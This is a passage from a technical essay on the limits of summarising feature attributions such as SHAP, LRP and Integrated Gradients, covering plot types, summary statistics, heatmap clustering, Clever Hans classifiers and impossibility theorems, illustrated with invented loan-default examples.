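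| Violin plot of signed values | Bulge near −0.05, with an almost invisible trace near 4.95 | Two equal bulges, near −0.25 and 0.25 |
| Beeswarm plot | Dense blue cluster at −0.05, ten red dots at 4.95 | Blue cluster at −0.25, red cluster at 0.25 |

The bar chart is the easiest to read and is enough for seeing which features receive the most relevance on average. It doesn't show whether a feature matters a little for everyone or a lot for a few people. A box plot can show this if the few people appear as outliers, but it hides separate groups within the box. In the penguin example, the relevances of bill length could form one group for each species, and the box would look much the same as if they were spread evenly.

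A violin plot shows such groups, but its outline depends on the amount of smoothing and can suggest values that no instance has. Strong smoothing would merge the applicants who rent and those who don't into a single bulge around zero. Rare cases are also hard to see because the outline is narrow where there are few instances.

Only the beeswarm plot shows how relevance relates to the feature's value. For missed payments, the dots would change from blue on the left to red on the right, showing that more missed payments go with a higher relevance for default. The colours would run the other way for income. In a nonlinear model, this pattern need not match the effect of changing the feature for a particular applicant. With many thousands of instances, the dots also merge into solid shapes, which makes it hard to judge how many instances lie where.

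These plots don't show which values belong to the same instance. If an applicant has an extreme relevance for bankruptcy, the reader can't find that applicant's relevance for income in the next column. The red line in innsight shows the values of one instance across the columns, and the interactive version lets users choose that instance from a list, which contains 20 instances by default.

innsight does not draw violin or beeswarm plots, but its function get_result() can return all the relevances as a table, together with each instance's prediction. For the penguins, an analyst could use this table to draw a beeswarm plot for the class "Adelie" and colour the dots by species. Koenen and Wright removed the species column from the test data before computing the relevances, so the analyst would first have to add it back from the original data.

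## What a summary over the test set hides

Classifiers that work in opposite ways can produce identical box plots, because a box plot leaves out the feature values and which relevances belong to the same instance.

### Two groups in one box

Suppose the relevance of loan length for "default" is +3 for half of the lender's test applicants and −3 for the other half. The box plot of signed values then has a median of zero, as it does for renting a home, and its box runs from −3 to 3. In the box plot of absolute values, the box shrinks to a line at 3, which doesn't show the signs.

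The median is also unstable in such a case. If 51 of 100 applicants are in the positive group, the median is +3, and if only 49 are, it is −3. Moving two applicants to the other group can therefore reverse the feature's apparent role, while the box stays the same.

### Three models with the same boxes

Suppose now that every applicant takes either a short or a long loan and has either a permanent or a temporary job, and that all four combinations are equally common. The lender could have any of three models:

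- In model A, a long loan and a temporary job each add 1.5 to the logit for default, while a short loan and a permanent job each subtract 1.5.
- Model B has the same effects with the signs reversed.
- In model C, the two features interact. A long loan with a temporary job, or a short loan with a permanent job, adds 3. The other two combinations subtract 3.

With the test set as the background, SHAP divides the joint effect in model C equally between the two features. The table gives the relevance of loan length first and that of the job second:

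| Loan | Job | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Temporary | +1.5, +1.5 | −1.5, −1.5 | +1.5, +1.5 |
| Long | Permanent | +1.5, −1.5 | −1.5, +1.5 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Short | Temporary | −1.5, +1.5 | +1.5, −1.5 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Short | Permanent | −1.5, −1.5 | +1.5, +1.5 | +1.5, +1.5 |

In all three models, each feature has a relevance of +1.5 for half of the applicants and −1.5 for the other half. The box plots are therefore identical, whether they show signed or absolute relevances. But for an applicant with a short loan and a permanent job, model A predicts a 5% probability of default, and models B and C predict 95%.

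A beeswarm plot coloured by feature value distinguishes A from B, because long loans lie on the right in one and on the left in the other. In model C, both colours appear on both sides, and the pattern becomes visible only if the analyst colours the dots for loan length by type of job. With 20 features, there are 380 ways to pair a plotted feature with a different colouring feature, so an analyst can easily miss an interaction they don't already suspect.

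### The row of medians

It is tempting to read a box plot from left to right, median by median, as a description of a typical prediction. Three invented applicants show why this can fail:

| | Missed payments | Income | Loan length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | +3 | +3 | 0 | +6 |
| Second applicant | +3 | 0 | +3 | +6 |
| Third applicant | 0 | +3 | +3 | +6 |
| Median | +3 | +3 | +3 | +9 |
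| Average | +2 | +2 | +2 | +6 |

Judging by the medians, all three features count against the typical applicant, but only two count against each actual applicant. The medians also add up to 9, although every applicant's logit is 6 above the baseline. The averages are 2 for each feature and add up to the correct total, but no applicant has a relevance of 2 for any feature.

Medians can also hide large relevances. If each applicant had a relevance of +3 for a different feature and zero for the other two, all the medians would be zero, even though every prediction had one clear main cause. A lender therefore can't use the medians to explain a refusal, even to an applicant who seems typical.

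### Four statistics instead of one

Many tools reduce each column to a single number, the mean absolute relevance, and rank the features by it. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons why this can mislead. A few outliers can raise a mean considerably. Readers may draw conclusions about individuals from a group average, an error known as the ecological fallacy. An average can also hide a model's harmful behaviour towards one group, such as older patients, which is a particular problem when people use the ranking to check whether the model is fair.

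They compared the mean with three other statistics:

| Statistic | Calculation | What a high value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | Average size of the relevances | The feature contributes much on average |
| Range | Largest signed relevance minus the smallest | The feature matters greatly for at least a few instances |
| Typical range | 95th percentile minus the 5th | The feature matters for a substantial group |
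| Frequency in the top three | Share of instances in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute relevances | The feature is often among the main contributors |

The lender's bankruptcy feature, which applies to 1% of applicants, has a range of 5 but a typical range of zero. For renting, both are 0.5, so the two statistics rank these features in opposite orders.

Okeson and her co-authors found similar reversals in real data. Their first model used the Adult data set, taken from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain, the profit from selling assets, ranked third by mean absolute SHAP value, at 0.73, while weekly working hours scored only 0.43. But working hours were among the top three features for 34% of people, and capital gain for 20%. Capital loss ranked eighth by the mean but second by range, because a few people had extremely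 high losses.

The second model used NHANES, a US health survey, to predict a person's relative risk of dying. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white count also ranked high by typical range. The white count therefore appears to matter for a larger group of people, while outliers may explain the red count's large range.

These summaries describe the training data. A model can fit unusual training instances very closely, so the rankings might differ on a test set. Like the box plots, all four statistics are identical for models A, B and C, so they don't show how these models differ.

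#### What developers did with the rankings

Okeson and her co-authors first interviewed ten machine-learning developers about their use of interpretability tools. All ten said they used rankings by mean absolute value, although the interviews were not specifically about such rankings. Some already knew that the mean can understate rare features with a strong influence.

Seven of the ten took part in a second study. Four worked with the Adult model, and three, who regularly used medical data, worked with the NHANES model. Each participant saw a notebook with the usual ranking and then one with all four rankings. For each notebook, they described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-specialist, and how they would start debugging it.

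Most participants concentrated on three to five highly ranked features with the first notebook, but became less sure of their answers with the second. One said that the rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is". Five of the seven looked for features whose rank changed from one statistic to another. One of them realized that outliers were raising the mean for capital gain. Another followed up a ranking and found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which suggested missing or wrongly entered values. A relevance map for one patient would have revealed this only if the analyst had happened to pick one of those patients.

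Both notebooks also contained beeswarm plots and a scatter plot for each feature. The participants had these full distributions from the start but were still overconfident at first. Several said the additional rankings were easier to digest.

The most common worry was time. One participant said people in industry are often under so much pressure that they might not look at the extra rankings. Okeson and her co-authors suggest that practice might reduce this problem, since nobody had used the four rankings for more than an hour.

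The study is good evidence that a single ranking can make experienced users too confident, but weaker evidence that four rankings improve their understanding, because the researchers did not score the answers for accuracy. Everyone also saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the new doubts may have come from spending longer with the model.

### Averaged heatmaps

Averaged heatmaps have the same weakness as median heatmaps when objects appear in different places. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with photographs of ships. A network recognised some ships mainly by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, but the average heatmap highlighted the centre of the image, where photographers tend to place ships.

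When brain scans are aligned to a common template, a bright area in the average map can point to an anatomical region. The average can still hide subgroups, because two groups of patients with relevance in different regions would produce an average that highlights both.

Averages can also work for ordinary photographs if the relevant detail has a fixed position. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) averaged heatmaps of boat photographs for a neural network and for a classifier using Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises many small patches of an image and passes the result to a linear classifier. The neural network's average was strongest in the middle of the picture, where the boat usually is, while the Fisher vector classifier's was strongest at the bottom, where the water is.

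Another option is to average over objects instead of pixel positions. Bach and his co-authors used boxes that people had drawn around the objects in each photograph, and calculated

μ = average relevance per pixel outside the box / average relevance per pixel inside the box

A high ratio means the classifier relies on the object's surroundings. The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the network, particularly for boats and aeroplanes. The ratio is approximate, since a box around an aeroplane at an angle also contains a lot of sky.

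Lapuschkin and his co-authors applied the same idea to networks that had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They saved each network at 200 stages of training and measured the relevance per pixel of the ball, the paddle and the gaps at the sides of the wall. The ball's relevance rose first, then the paddle's. The gaps gained relevance after about 40 stages, when the networks began to tunnel through the wall, a strategy that earns many points. Averaging the relevance maps pixel by pixel would have blurred the ball and paddle because they move.

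Summaries by object avoid the alignment problem, but an analyst has to choose the objects in advance, so these summaries can't show that a classifier relies on something nobody thought to mark.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

Bach and his co-authors found such a case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. The neural network and the Fisher vector classifier detected horses about equally well. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above those without, was 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

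LRP heatmaps showed that the network and the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in different ways. The network's relevance lay on the horse and rider. For some pictures, almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay in the bottom left corner, on a small tag that named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag like this, and it was distinctive of that class. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

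Lapuschkin and his co-authors call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's reactions. The test score did not reveal the problem because the test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures. The averaged heatmap revealed it because the tag was nearly always near the same corner, but could not show that the classifier treated pictures with and without the tag differently.

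#### Clustering the heatmaps

To find such groups, Lapuschkin and his co-authors developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps by similarity:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for each picture of a class.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same size and shape.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, which produces a network of links called a graph.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes the links, and use them to estimate the number of groups.
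5. Inspect examples from each group.

The fourth step works because a graph with k completely separate parts has exactly k eigenvalues equal to zero. Real groups usually have some links between them, so the analyst looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a clear jump.

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures. The relevance lay on the horse and rider in one group, and on wooden hurdles and other signs of a riding competition in another. In the remaining two, the classifier relied on the source tag. One of these groups contained upright pictures and the other wide ones, and SpRAy probably separated them because shrinking the pictures to a common shape put the tag in different places. Clustering therefore does not entirely remove the alignment problem.

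SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network, which had looked sound in the horse pictures. The network needs square inputs, so the software pads rectangular photographs by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, this padding is mostly blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. Lapuschkin and his co-authors had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

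Single heatmaps can mislead as much as averages. Someone who looked only at the network's horse heatmaps would have concluded that it relied on the right objects. A summary of the whole data set can draw attention to pictures nobody would have picked out.

A person must still examine the groups and decide which ones are suspicious. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) reduces this work by scoring how clearly the groups within each class separate, so an analyst with many classes can start with the highest scores. A high score is only a reason to examine the class, because there may be good reasons for a classifier to recognise two kinds of horse picture in different ways.

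### Summaries for groups and regions

If the analyst already knows which groups might differ, the simplest solution is to draw a separate box for each. van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, did this for a model that predicts how long patients with colorectal cancer survive without a relapse. They plotted the relevance of the patients' genetic data separately for each of four tumour stages and found differences that a single box for all patients would have hidden. These differences were much larger when the genetic data entered the Shapley calculation before the tumour stage, which gave the genes credit for their influence on the stage.

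Clustering can find groups the analyst does not know about. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) used simulated data in which one class consisted of two subgroups. In one subgroup, the first feature had positive relevance and the second had negative relevance. In the other, the signs were reversed. The study recovered both subgroups by clustering the rows of SHAP values and plotted the average row of each cluster. These averages are informative because each feature's values have the same sign within a cluster.

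But clustering relevances can't find every interaction. In model C, an applicant with a long loan and a temporary job has the same relevances as one with a short loan and a permanent job, so they end up in the same cluster. Yet a longer loan would raise the risk for people with temporary jobs and lower it for those with permanent ones.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026) discuss the same difficulty in *Regional Explanations*. Their method, R-LOCO, compares a model trained on all features with models each trained without one feature. For every instance, it records how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature. It then clusters instances with similar scores and assigns each instance the average scores of its cluster.

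One test of R-LOCO uses a function that equals X₁ + X₂ when X₆ is zero or negative, and X₃ + X₄ when X₆ is positive. Only two of the first four features matter for any one instance. A summary of the whole data set gives all four about the same importance, so only 50% of the features it selected for an instance were correct. R-LOCO reached 97%, and clusters based on the feature values instead of the importance scores reached 89%. For a function with more complicated interactions, R-LOCO reached only 67%.

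Amoukou and Brunel also describe a function on which their basic method fails. It equals X₂ when X₁ is zero or positive, and −X₂ when X₁ is negative. The scores are squared errors without a sign, so they are the same in both cases. They propose adding signed scores to separate the cases, but this does not fully solve the problem. An instance with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0.5 has the same output and the same scores, signs included, as one with X₁ = −1 and X₂ = −0.5. The analyst also needs the feature values to tell them apart.

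On a real diabetes data set, replacing each instance's SHAP values with its cluster's average did not identify important features any better than the original values did. Amoukou and Brunel conclude that SHAP values contain too little information to find distinct regions. The test does not fully support this conclusion, because averaging also discards details about each instance. Clusters can be useful for finding subgroups even if their averages are no better for explaining single predictions.

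#### Splitting by feature values

*GRANITE* uses the feature values directly. It finds its regions as a decision tree does, with rules such as "working day or not". One of its examples is

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

where X₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Averaged over both values of X₂, the effect of X₁ is zero. After a split on X₂, it is 3X₁ in one region and −3X₁ in the other. For the same reason, splitting the applicants by type of job would resolve model C.

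The paper also applies the method to a model of hourly bicycle rentals. Predicted rentals peak during the rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days. The average over all days mixes these patterns. To measure how much such an average hides, *GRANITE* compares curves that show how the prediction for a single instance changes when one feature varies with the average of these curves. The gap between them fell to 30% of its original size after one level of splits, 12% after two, and 4% after three.

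Rules like these are easier to describe than clusters of relevances. They work best when a feature's effect changes abruptly, as it does between working days and weekends. If the effect changes gradually, the method may need so many regions that the summary is no longer simple. The method's memory use also grows with the square of the number of instances, so the bicycle example used 1,000 test instances to find the regions.

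### Spread and uncertainty

A tall box means that a feature's relevance varies greatly between instances, not that the median or average is uncertain. For the lender's nine applicants, the absolute relevances of missed payments have an average of 1.27 and a box from 0.6 to 1.5. With 900 applicants and the same distribution, the box would be the same. But with a fixed baseline, the standard error of the average, which measures how much the average would typically vary between samples of applicants, would fall from about 0.37 to 0.035.

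A box plot doesn't show how many instances each box summarises, so a plot with subgroups should state the number in each. The cancer data include 845 patients, but only 169 are in the test set. If the test set has the same mix of tumour stages as the full data, the boxes for the first and last stages are each based on only about 11 patients.

Such standard errors treat the trained model as fixed. Van de Wiel and his co-authors make the same assumption in their statistical tests and point out that the tests leave out the uncertainty from training. To measure that uncertainty, an analyst has to retrain the model and repeat the explanation.

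#### Confidence intervals for SHAP summaries

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, developed confidence intervals for the mean absolute and the mean squared SHAP value. The intervals describe the SHAP values of the function that gives the true expected outcome for any set of feature values, not those of a particular trained model. For a yes/no outcome, this function gives the true probability of "yes".

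Averaging a trained model's absolute SHAP values over a test set can give the wrong relevance for a feature, however large the test set is. Suppose a feature has no real effect, but because of noise in the training data, the model gives it a relevance of +0.1 for half the instances and −0.1 for the rest. The mean absolute value is 0.1 instead of zero. A larger test set only makes the standard error smaller, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

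Whitehouse and his co-authors show that the simple approach works only if the model's typical error shrinks faster than 1/√n as the number of observations n grows, which is not realistic. Their method adds correction terms for the errors in the estimated function and in its SHAP values. The usual corrections fail for the mean absolute value because the absolute value function has a sharp corner at zero. The method replaces this function with a smooth curve that gets closer to it as n grows.

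The right interval depends on the question. A medical researcher who wants to know whether a blood test helps to predict a disease needs the corrected estimate. For an auditor who wants to know what the lender's existing model does, 0.1 is the correct answer in the example, because the model does respond to the irrelevant feature. An ordinary standard error over the test set is then enough, provided that the relevances are accurate and the test applicants are a random sample.

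#### Adding direction to the ranking

In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) propose a table that reports a feature's importance and direction separately. They select the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and then fit a linear formula to the model's outputs. For each feature, the table lists the SHAP importance and the linear coefficient with its confidence interval. It also reports how much the coefficients change when the analyst resamples the data, and the formula's fidelity, which is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the formula reproduces.

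A feature can be important without consistently raising or lowering the output. Kim and his co-authors use a function of the form aX₁² + bX₂. For 2X₁² + X₂, with both features independent and following a standard normal distribution, the mean absolute SHAP values are 1.94 for X₁ and 0.80 for X₂. But the linear coefficient of X₁ is zero, because large positive and large negative values both raise the output. The fidelity is only 0.11, so the linear formula misses most of what the model does.

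The confidence intervals do not account for the use of the same data to select the table's features, and neither the intervals nor the resampling involves retraining the model. Kim and his co-authors designed the table for models that predict a number, but an analyst could apply the same calculation to a classifier's logit.

For the lender's three models, the table would contain what the box plots leave out:

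| | SHAP importance of each feature | Coefficient of a long loan | Coefficient of a temporary job | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.5 | +0.71 | +0.71 | 1 |
| Model B | 1.5 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |
| Model C | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coefficients are standardised. For model C, high importance with zero fidelity shows that a linear summary fails, but not why. The analyst would still have to split the applicants by type of job to find the interaction.

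## Why relevance does not prove influence

Koenen and Wright concluded from their penguin plots that bill length and bill depth strongly influence the class "Adelie". A sentence like this can make at least four different claims. For the lender's model, they would be:

1. The model's score changes with the feature. With one missed payment fewer, Cleo's logit for default would fall from 2.5 to 1.6.
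2. The predicted class changes with the feature. If the lender refuses everyone whose predicted probability of default is above 50%, one missed payment fewer would not help Cleo, at 83%, but three fewer would, at 45%.
3. The feature is associated with the true class in the data. Past customers who missed more payments defaulted more often.
4. The feature causes the class in the world. Missing payments makes people more likely to default, and doesn't just tend to accompany another cause, such as losing a job.

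The claims about the score and the predicted class concern the model, the claim about association concerns the data, and the causal claim concerns the world.

An attribution directly supports only the claim about the score, and only in a weak form. If an exact computation of Integrated Gradients or marginal SHAP gives a feature nonzero relevance, the output must respond to that feature somewhere. For Integrated Gradients, this happens on the line from the baseline to the instance, and for marginal SHAP, at one of the mixtures of feature values that the method evaluates. Conditional SHAP doesn't support even this claim, because it can give relevance to a feature that the model ignores if that feature carries information about other features.

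Cleo's refusal shows that a feature's relevance to the score may not indicate whether changing that feature would reverse the decision. Relative to the average applicant, missed payments have a relevance of +2.7 and income has a relevance of −1.0, so missed payments are the obvious reason to give for the refusal. But Cleo can't undo them. A monthly income above 6,500 euros would reverse the decision, even though income already counts in Cleo's favour and so would not appear on a list of reasons for the refusal.

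Many companies produce such lists from SHAP or LIME scores to comply with consumer protection rules, according to Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues. (LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the instance.) The rules are partly meant to help people improve their outcomes, but Cheon and colleagues show that the lists can undermine this purpose by highlighting features that people could not change to get a better decision.

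### Zero relevance for a feature the model uses

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values over a data set and discard the features with the lowest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) showed in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that this is unsafe even if a feature's SHAP value is exactly zero for every instance. In their counterexample, the data lie on a ring in the plane of two features. The model's output clearly varies with both features around the ring, but the first feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on it.

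A smaller example has the same property and is easy to check by hand. The output is x₁ if x₂ is 0, and −3x₁ if x₂ is 1. Only three combinations of values occur in the data:

| x₁ | x₂ | Share of the data | Output | SHAP value of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 25% | −1 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 25% | +1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | none | +3 | +2 |
| +1 | 1 | none | −3 | −2 |

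The output equals x₁ for every instance in the data, yet x₁ always has a SHAP value of zero and x₂ receives all the relevance.

The instance (1, 0) shows why. The average output over the data is 0. If x₁ switches to its actual value first, SHAP averages the outputs for x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which are equally common. These outputs are 1 and −3, so the average falls to −1. If x₂ switches first, the average stays at 0, and switching x₁ then raises it to 1. The changes from switching x₁ are therefore −1 and +1, which cancel.

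The output of −3 belongs to the combination (1, 1), which never occurs in the data. SHAP evaluates the model there because it mixes values from different instances. A model's outputs for impossible combinations have no effect on its real predictions, so they can hide its use of a feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an optimisation program to find outputs that do this for the ring. Their example proves that zero relevance can mislead, but not that it often does in trained models. They note that Slack and others exploited the same weakness in 2020 to make an unfair model look fair.

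#### Shuffling the columns

The solution is to check SHAP values on the impossible combinations too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as all combinations that can arise when each feature takes any of its values independently of the others. For the ring, this is a full square. They prove that a function ignores a feature everywhere on the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on it. The extended support includes the real instances, so a feature whose SHAP value is zero everywhere on it is safe to discard.

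In practice, few features have a value of exactly zero, and nobody can check every combination. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose a simple change to the usual procedure:

1. Shuffle each column of the data separately, so that every feature keeps its values but loses its connection to the others.
2. Compute the SHAP values for the shuffled rows, with the shuffled rows as the background.
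3. Average the absolute values for each feature.

In the small example, the combinations (−1, 1) and (1, 1) each make up 12.5% of the shuffled data on average. The mean absolute SHAP value of x₁ rises from 0 to 0.5, so the feature no longer looks useless.

The guarantee for small averages applies to outputs between 0 and 1, such as probabilities. If the model has d features and the average for one of them is at most ε, there is a function g that doesn't use this feature and satisfies

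average of (f − g)² over the shuffled distribution < d²ε

A similar result, with an added term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP, the most widely used method for estimating SHAP values. The result holds even if the estimates are not close to the true SHAP values.

The bound is loose. A constant guess of 0.5 uses no features and is never off by more than 0.5, so its average squared error is at most 0.25. With ten features, the bound is below 0.25 only if ε is below 0.0025. It guarantees a typical error of at most 0.1 only if ε is 0.0001 or less.

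The guarantee also applies to the shuffled data, which can differ greatly from the real data. Suppose two features each have 100 equally common values and always match. Only 1% of the shuffled rows then have matching values. A replacement function could have an error of 1 on every real instance, yet this would add only 0.01 to the average error over the shuffled rows. An analyst who wants to drop a feature should therefore also measure the error on real data.

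A large average relevance after shuffling doesn't show that the model needs the feature for real instances, because all of that relevance may come from impossible combinations of feature values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues intend their procedure for people who would use SHAP to select features anyway. They don't recommend it as a first choice, since better methods exist.

### Relevance for a feature the decision does not need

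A feature can also have considerable relevance without mattering to the decision. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, demonstrate this with classifiers small enough to write out in full. One of them could be a lender's rule that judges existing customers by their account history and new customers by an outside credit report:

| Existing customer | Good history | Good credit report | Approved |
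|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the sixth row, an existing customer with a bad history and a good credit report is refused. The first two features guarantee this, whatever the report contains.

Huang and Marques-Silva look for all the smallest sets of feature values that guarantee the prediction in this way. They call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to none of these sets. "Dispensable" is clearer here, since relevance also means an attribution score. For the sixth row, the only such set consists of customer status and history, so the credit report is dispensable.

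If all eight combinations are equally common, the exact Shapley values for two of the rows are:

| Applicant | Existing customer | History | Credit report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customer, bad history, good report: refused | −1/4 | −3/8 | +1/8 |
| Existing customer, good history, good report: approved | 0 | +3/8 | +1/8 |

The credit report gets +1/8 in the first case, even though it is dispensable. In the second case, being an existing customer gets zero, even though an existing customer with a good history is always approved. A good history and a good credit report together also guarantee approval.

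Here the dispensable feature at least has the smallest value in its row. In a model with two yes/no features that predicts a number, even the ranking is wrong:

| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the instance (1, 1), the prediction is 1 because x₁ is 1, and x₂ makes no difference. But the Shapley value is 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a version of this example with continuous features and the same two Shapley values.

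*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are yes/no functions in which Shapley values rank dispensable features above needed ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value is dispensable.

#### What the Shapley value measures instead

Defenders of SHAP can reply that the credit report's +1/8 correctly answers a different question. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes the standard definition, in which SHAP tracks how the model's expected output changes as more features take their actual values. In three of the six possible orders, the credit report comes before the customer status. The customer might then still be new, so a good report raises the expected approval rate by 25 percentage points. In the other three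 orders, the report changes nothing, so the average is 1/8.

Huang and Marques-Silva cite an earlier description of Shapley values in which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The underlying mathematical rule applies only to features that never change the output, whatever the combination of other features. The credit report changes the output for every new customer, so the rule doesn't require its contribution to be zero.

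The reply successfully defends the calculation, but not the way many people use it. The lender did not take the credit report into account, and a bad report would not have made matters worse, but a refused customer who sees a positive value for the report may reasonably assume the opposite.

Explaining a different output sometimes helps. In the two-feature model, one could explain whether the prediction equals 1, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The Shapley values for (1, 1) would then be 1/2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, as they should be. This doesn't help with the lender's rule, whose output is already a yes or no.

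Huang and Marques-Silva doubt that any change to the definition could solve the problem without a lot of computation. For one class of logical circuits, deciding whether a feature is dispensable is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also solve many other problems that have no known fast solution. A score that was quick to compute and zero for exactly the dispensable features would provide such a method. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest counting how often each feature appears in the minimal sufficient sets, with more weight for smaller sets, but the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

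In a comparison with exact Shapley values for all 3,200 possible inputs of six small classifiers, the SHAP software ranked every pair of features correctly for only 113 inputs, or 3.5%. Rankings can therefore mislead an analyst because of errors in estimating Shapley values, as well as because of how the values are defined.

### The impossibility theorems

The examples so far use specially chosen models, but Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim published a more general result in 2024 for methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's relevance depends only on its own function. They proved that if a model belongs to a moderately rich class, as neural networks easily do, relevances from these methods can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves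 near an instance.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that if a model uses only one feature, a complete method that gives unused features zero relevance must assign the whole difference f(x) − f(x′) to that feature. The relevance therefore does not depend on the shape of the function between the baseline x′ and the instance x.

Take a baseline of 0, an instance of 2, and four functions that start at 0 and may bend at 1:

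| Function | From 0 to 1 | From 1 to 2 and beyond | Relevance at 2 | Effect of a small increase at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises by 0.5 | Rises by 0.5 per unit | +1 | Output rises |
| B | Rises by 2 | Falls by 1 per unit | +1 | Output falls |
| C | Rises by 1 | Stays flat | +1 | None |
| D | Falls by 2 | Rises by 1 per unit | −1 | Output rises |

Someone who knows only that the relevance is +1 can't tell A, B and C apart. A negative relevance doesn't determine the direction either, as D shows. Because of linearity, a model that adds up several such functions can have the same problem for every feature at once. A network needs only a few ReLUs to produce these bends.

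Suppose an analyst uses a rule to decide from the relevances whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. Functions A and B have the same relevance, so the rule must give the answer "yes" with the same probability p for both. It is then right about A with probability p and right about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would under random guessing, where the analyst tosses a coin without looking at the relevances.

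This is a worst-case result. It means that completeness and linearity alone can't justify the conclusion. It doesn't imply that half of all conclusions from SHAP values are wrong, because training may rarely produce a function like B. Bilodeau and his co-authors extend the result to finding spurious features and to recommending changes that would improve a person's outcome.

The theorem concerns what users can infer from attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Other papers sometimes describe it incorrectly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) says that completeness and linearity can't coexist, and Sarpong and Commey write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

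#### What escapes the theorems

This conclusion assumes that the model can be nonlinear between the baseline and the instance. If the model is known to be linear, dividing a feature's relevance by its distance from the baseline gives the coefficient, and with it the effect of any change. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend this to nearly linear models. For a smooth model, the relevances from a complete and linear method equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under an additional condition on the method, the remainder is at most proportional to the model's largest curvature, so relevances describe the model's local behaviour more reliably when its curvature is small.

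*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by counting equations. For a model with d features, SHAP computes its values from the prediction and 2ᵈ − 1 average outputs, one for each set of known features except the full set. Someone who knows the prediction and the SHAP values has only d equations for these averages. With ten features, that is ten equations for 1,023 unknowns. Many models may fit the same SHAP values if the class of possible models is very rich, but in a more restricted class the same values can rule out most of the candidates.

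The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that use only the classifier's behavior close to the instance. The gradient is one, since it describes exactly the small changes that the relevances in the table fail to reveal. Another is VARSHAP, which Gajewski and colleagues developed in response to this problem. It adds random noise to the instance, measures the variance of the output, and uses the Shapley formula to divide the reduction in variance that results from fixing each feature at its actual value. VARSHAP's relevances add up to minus the original variance, not to the difference from a baseline output, so the theorem's completeness condition doesn't hold.

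VARSHAP does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. In a linear model, it gives each feature a relevance of minus the squared coefficient times the variance of the feature's noise. Coefficients of +3 and −3 therefore give the same relevance, so an analyst cannot tell from it whether more income would help an applicant.

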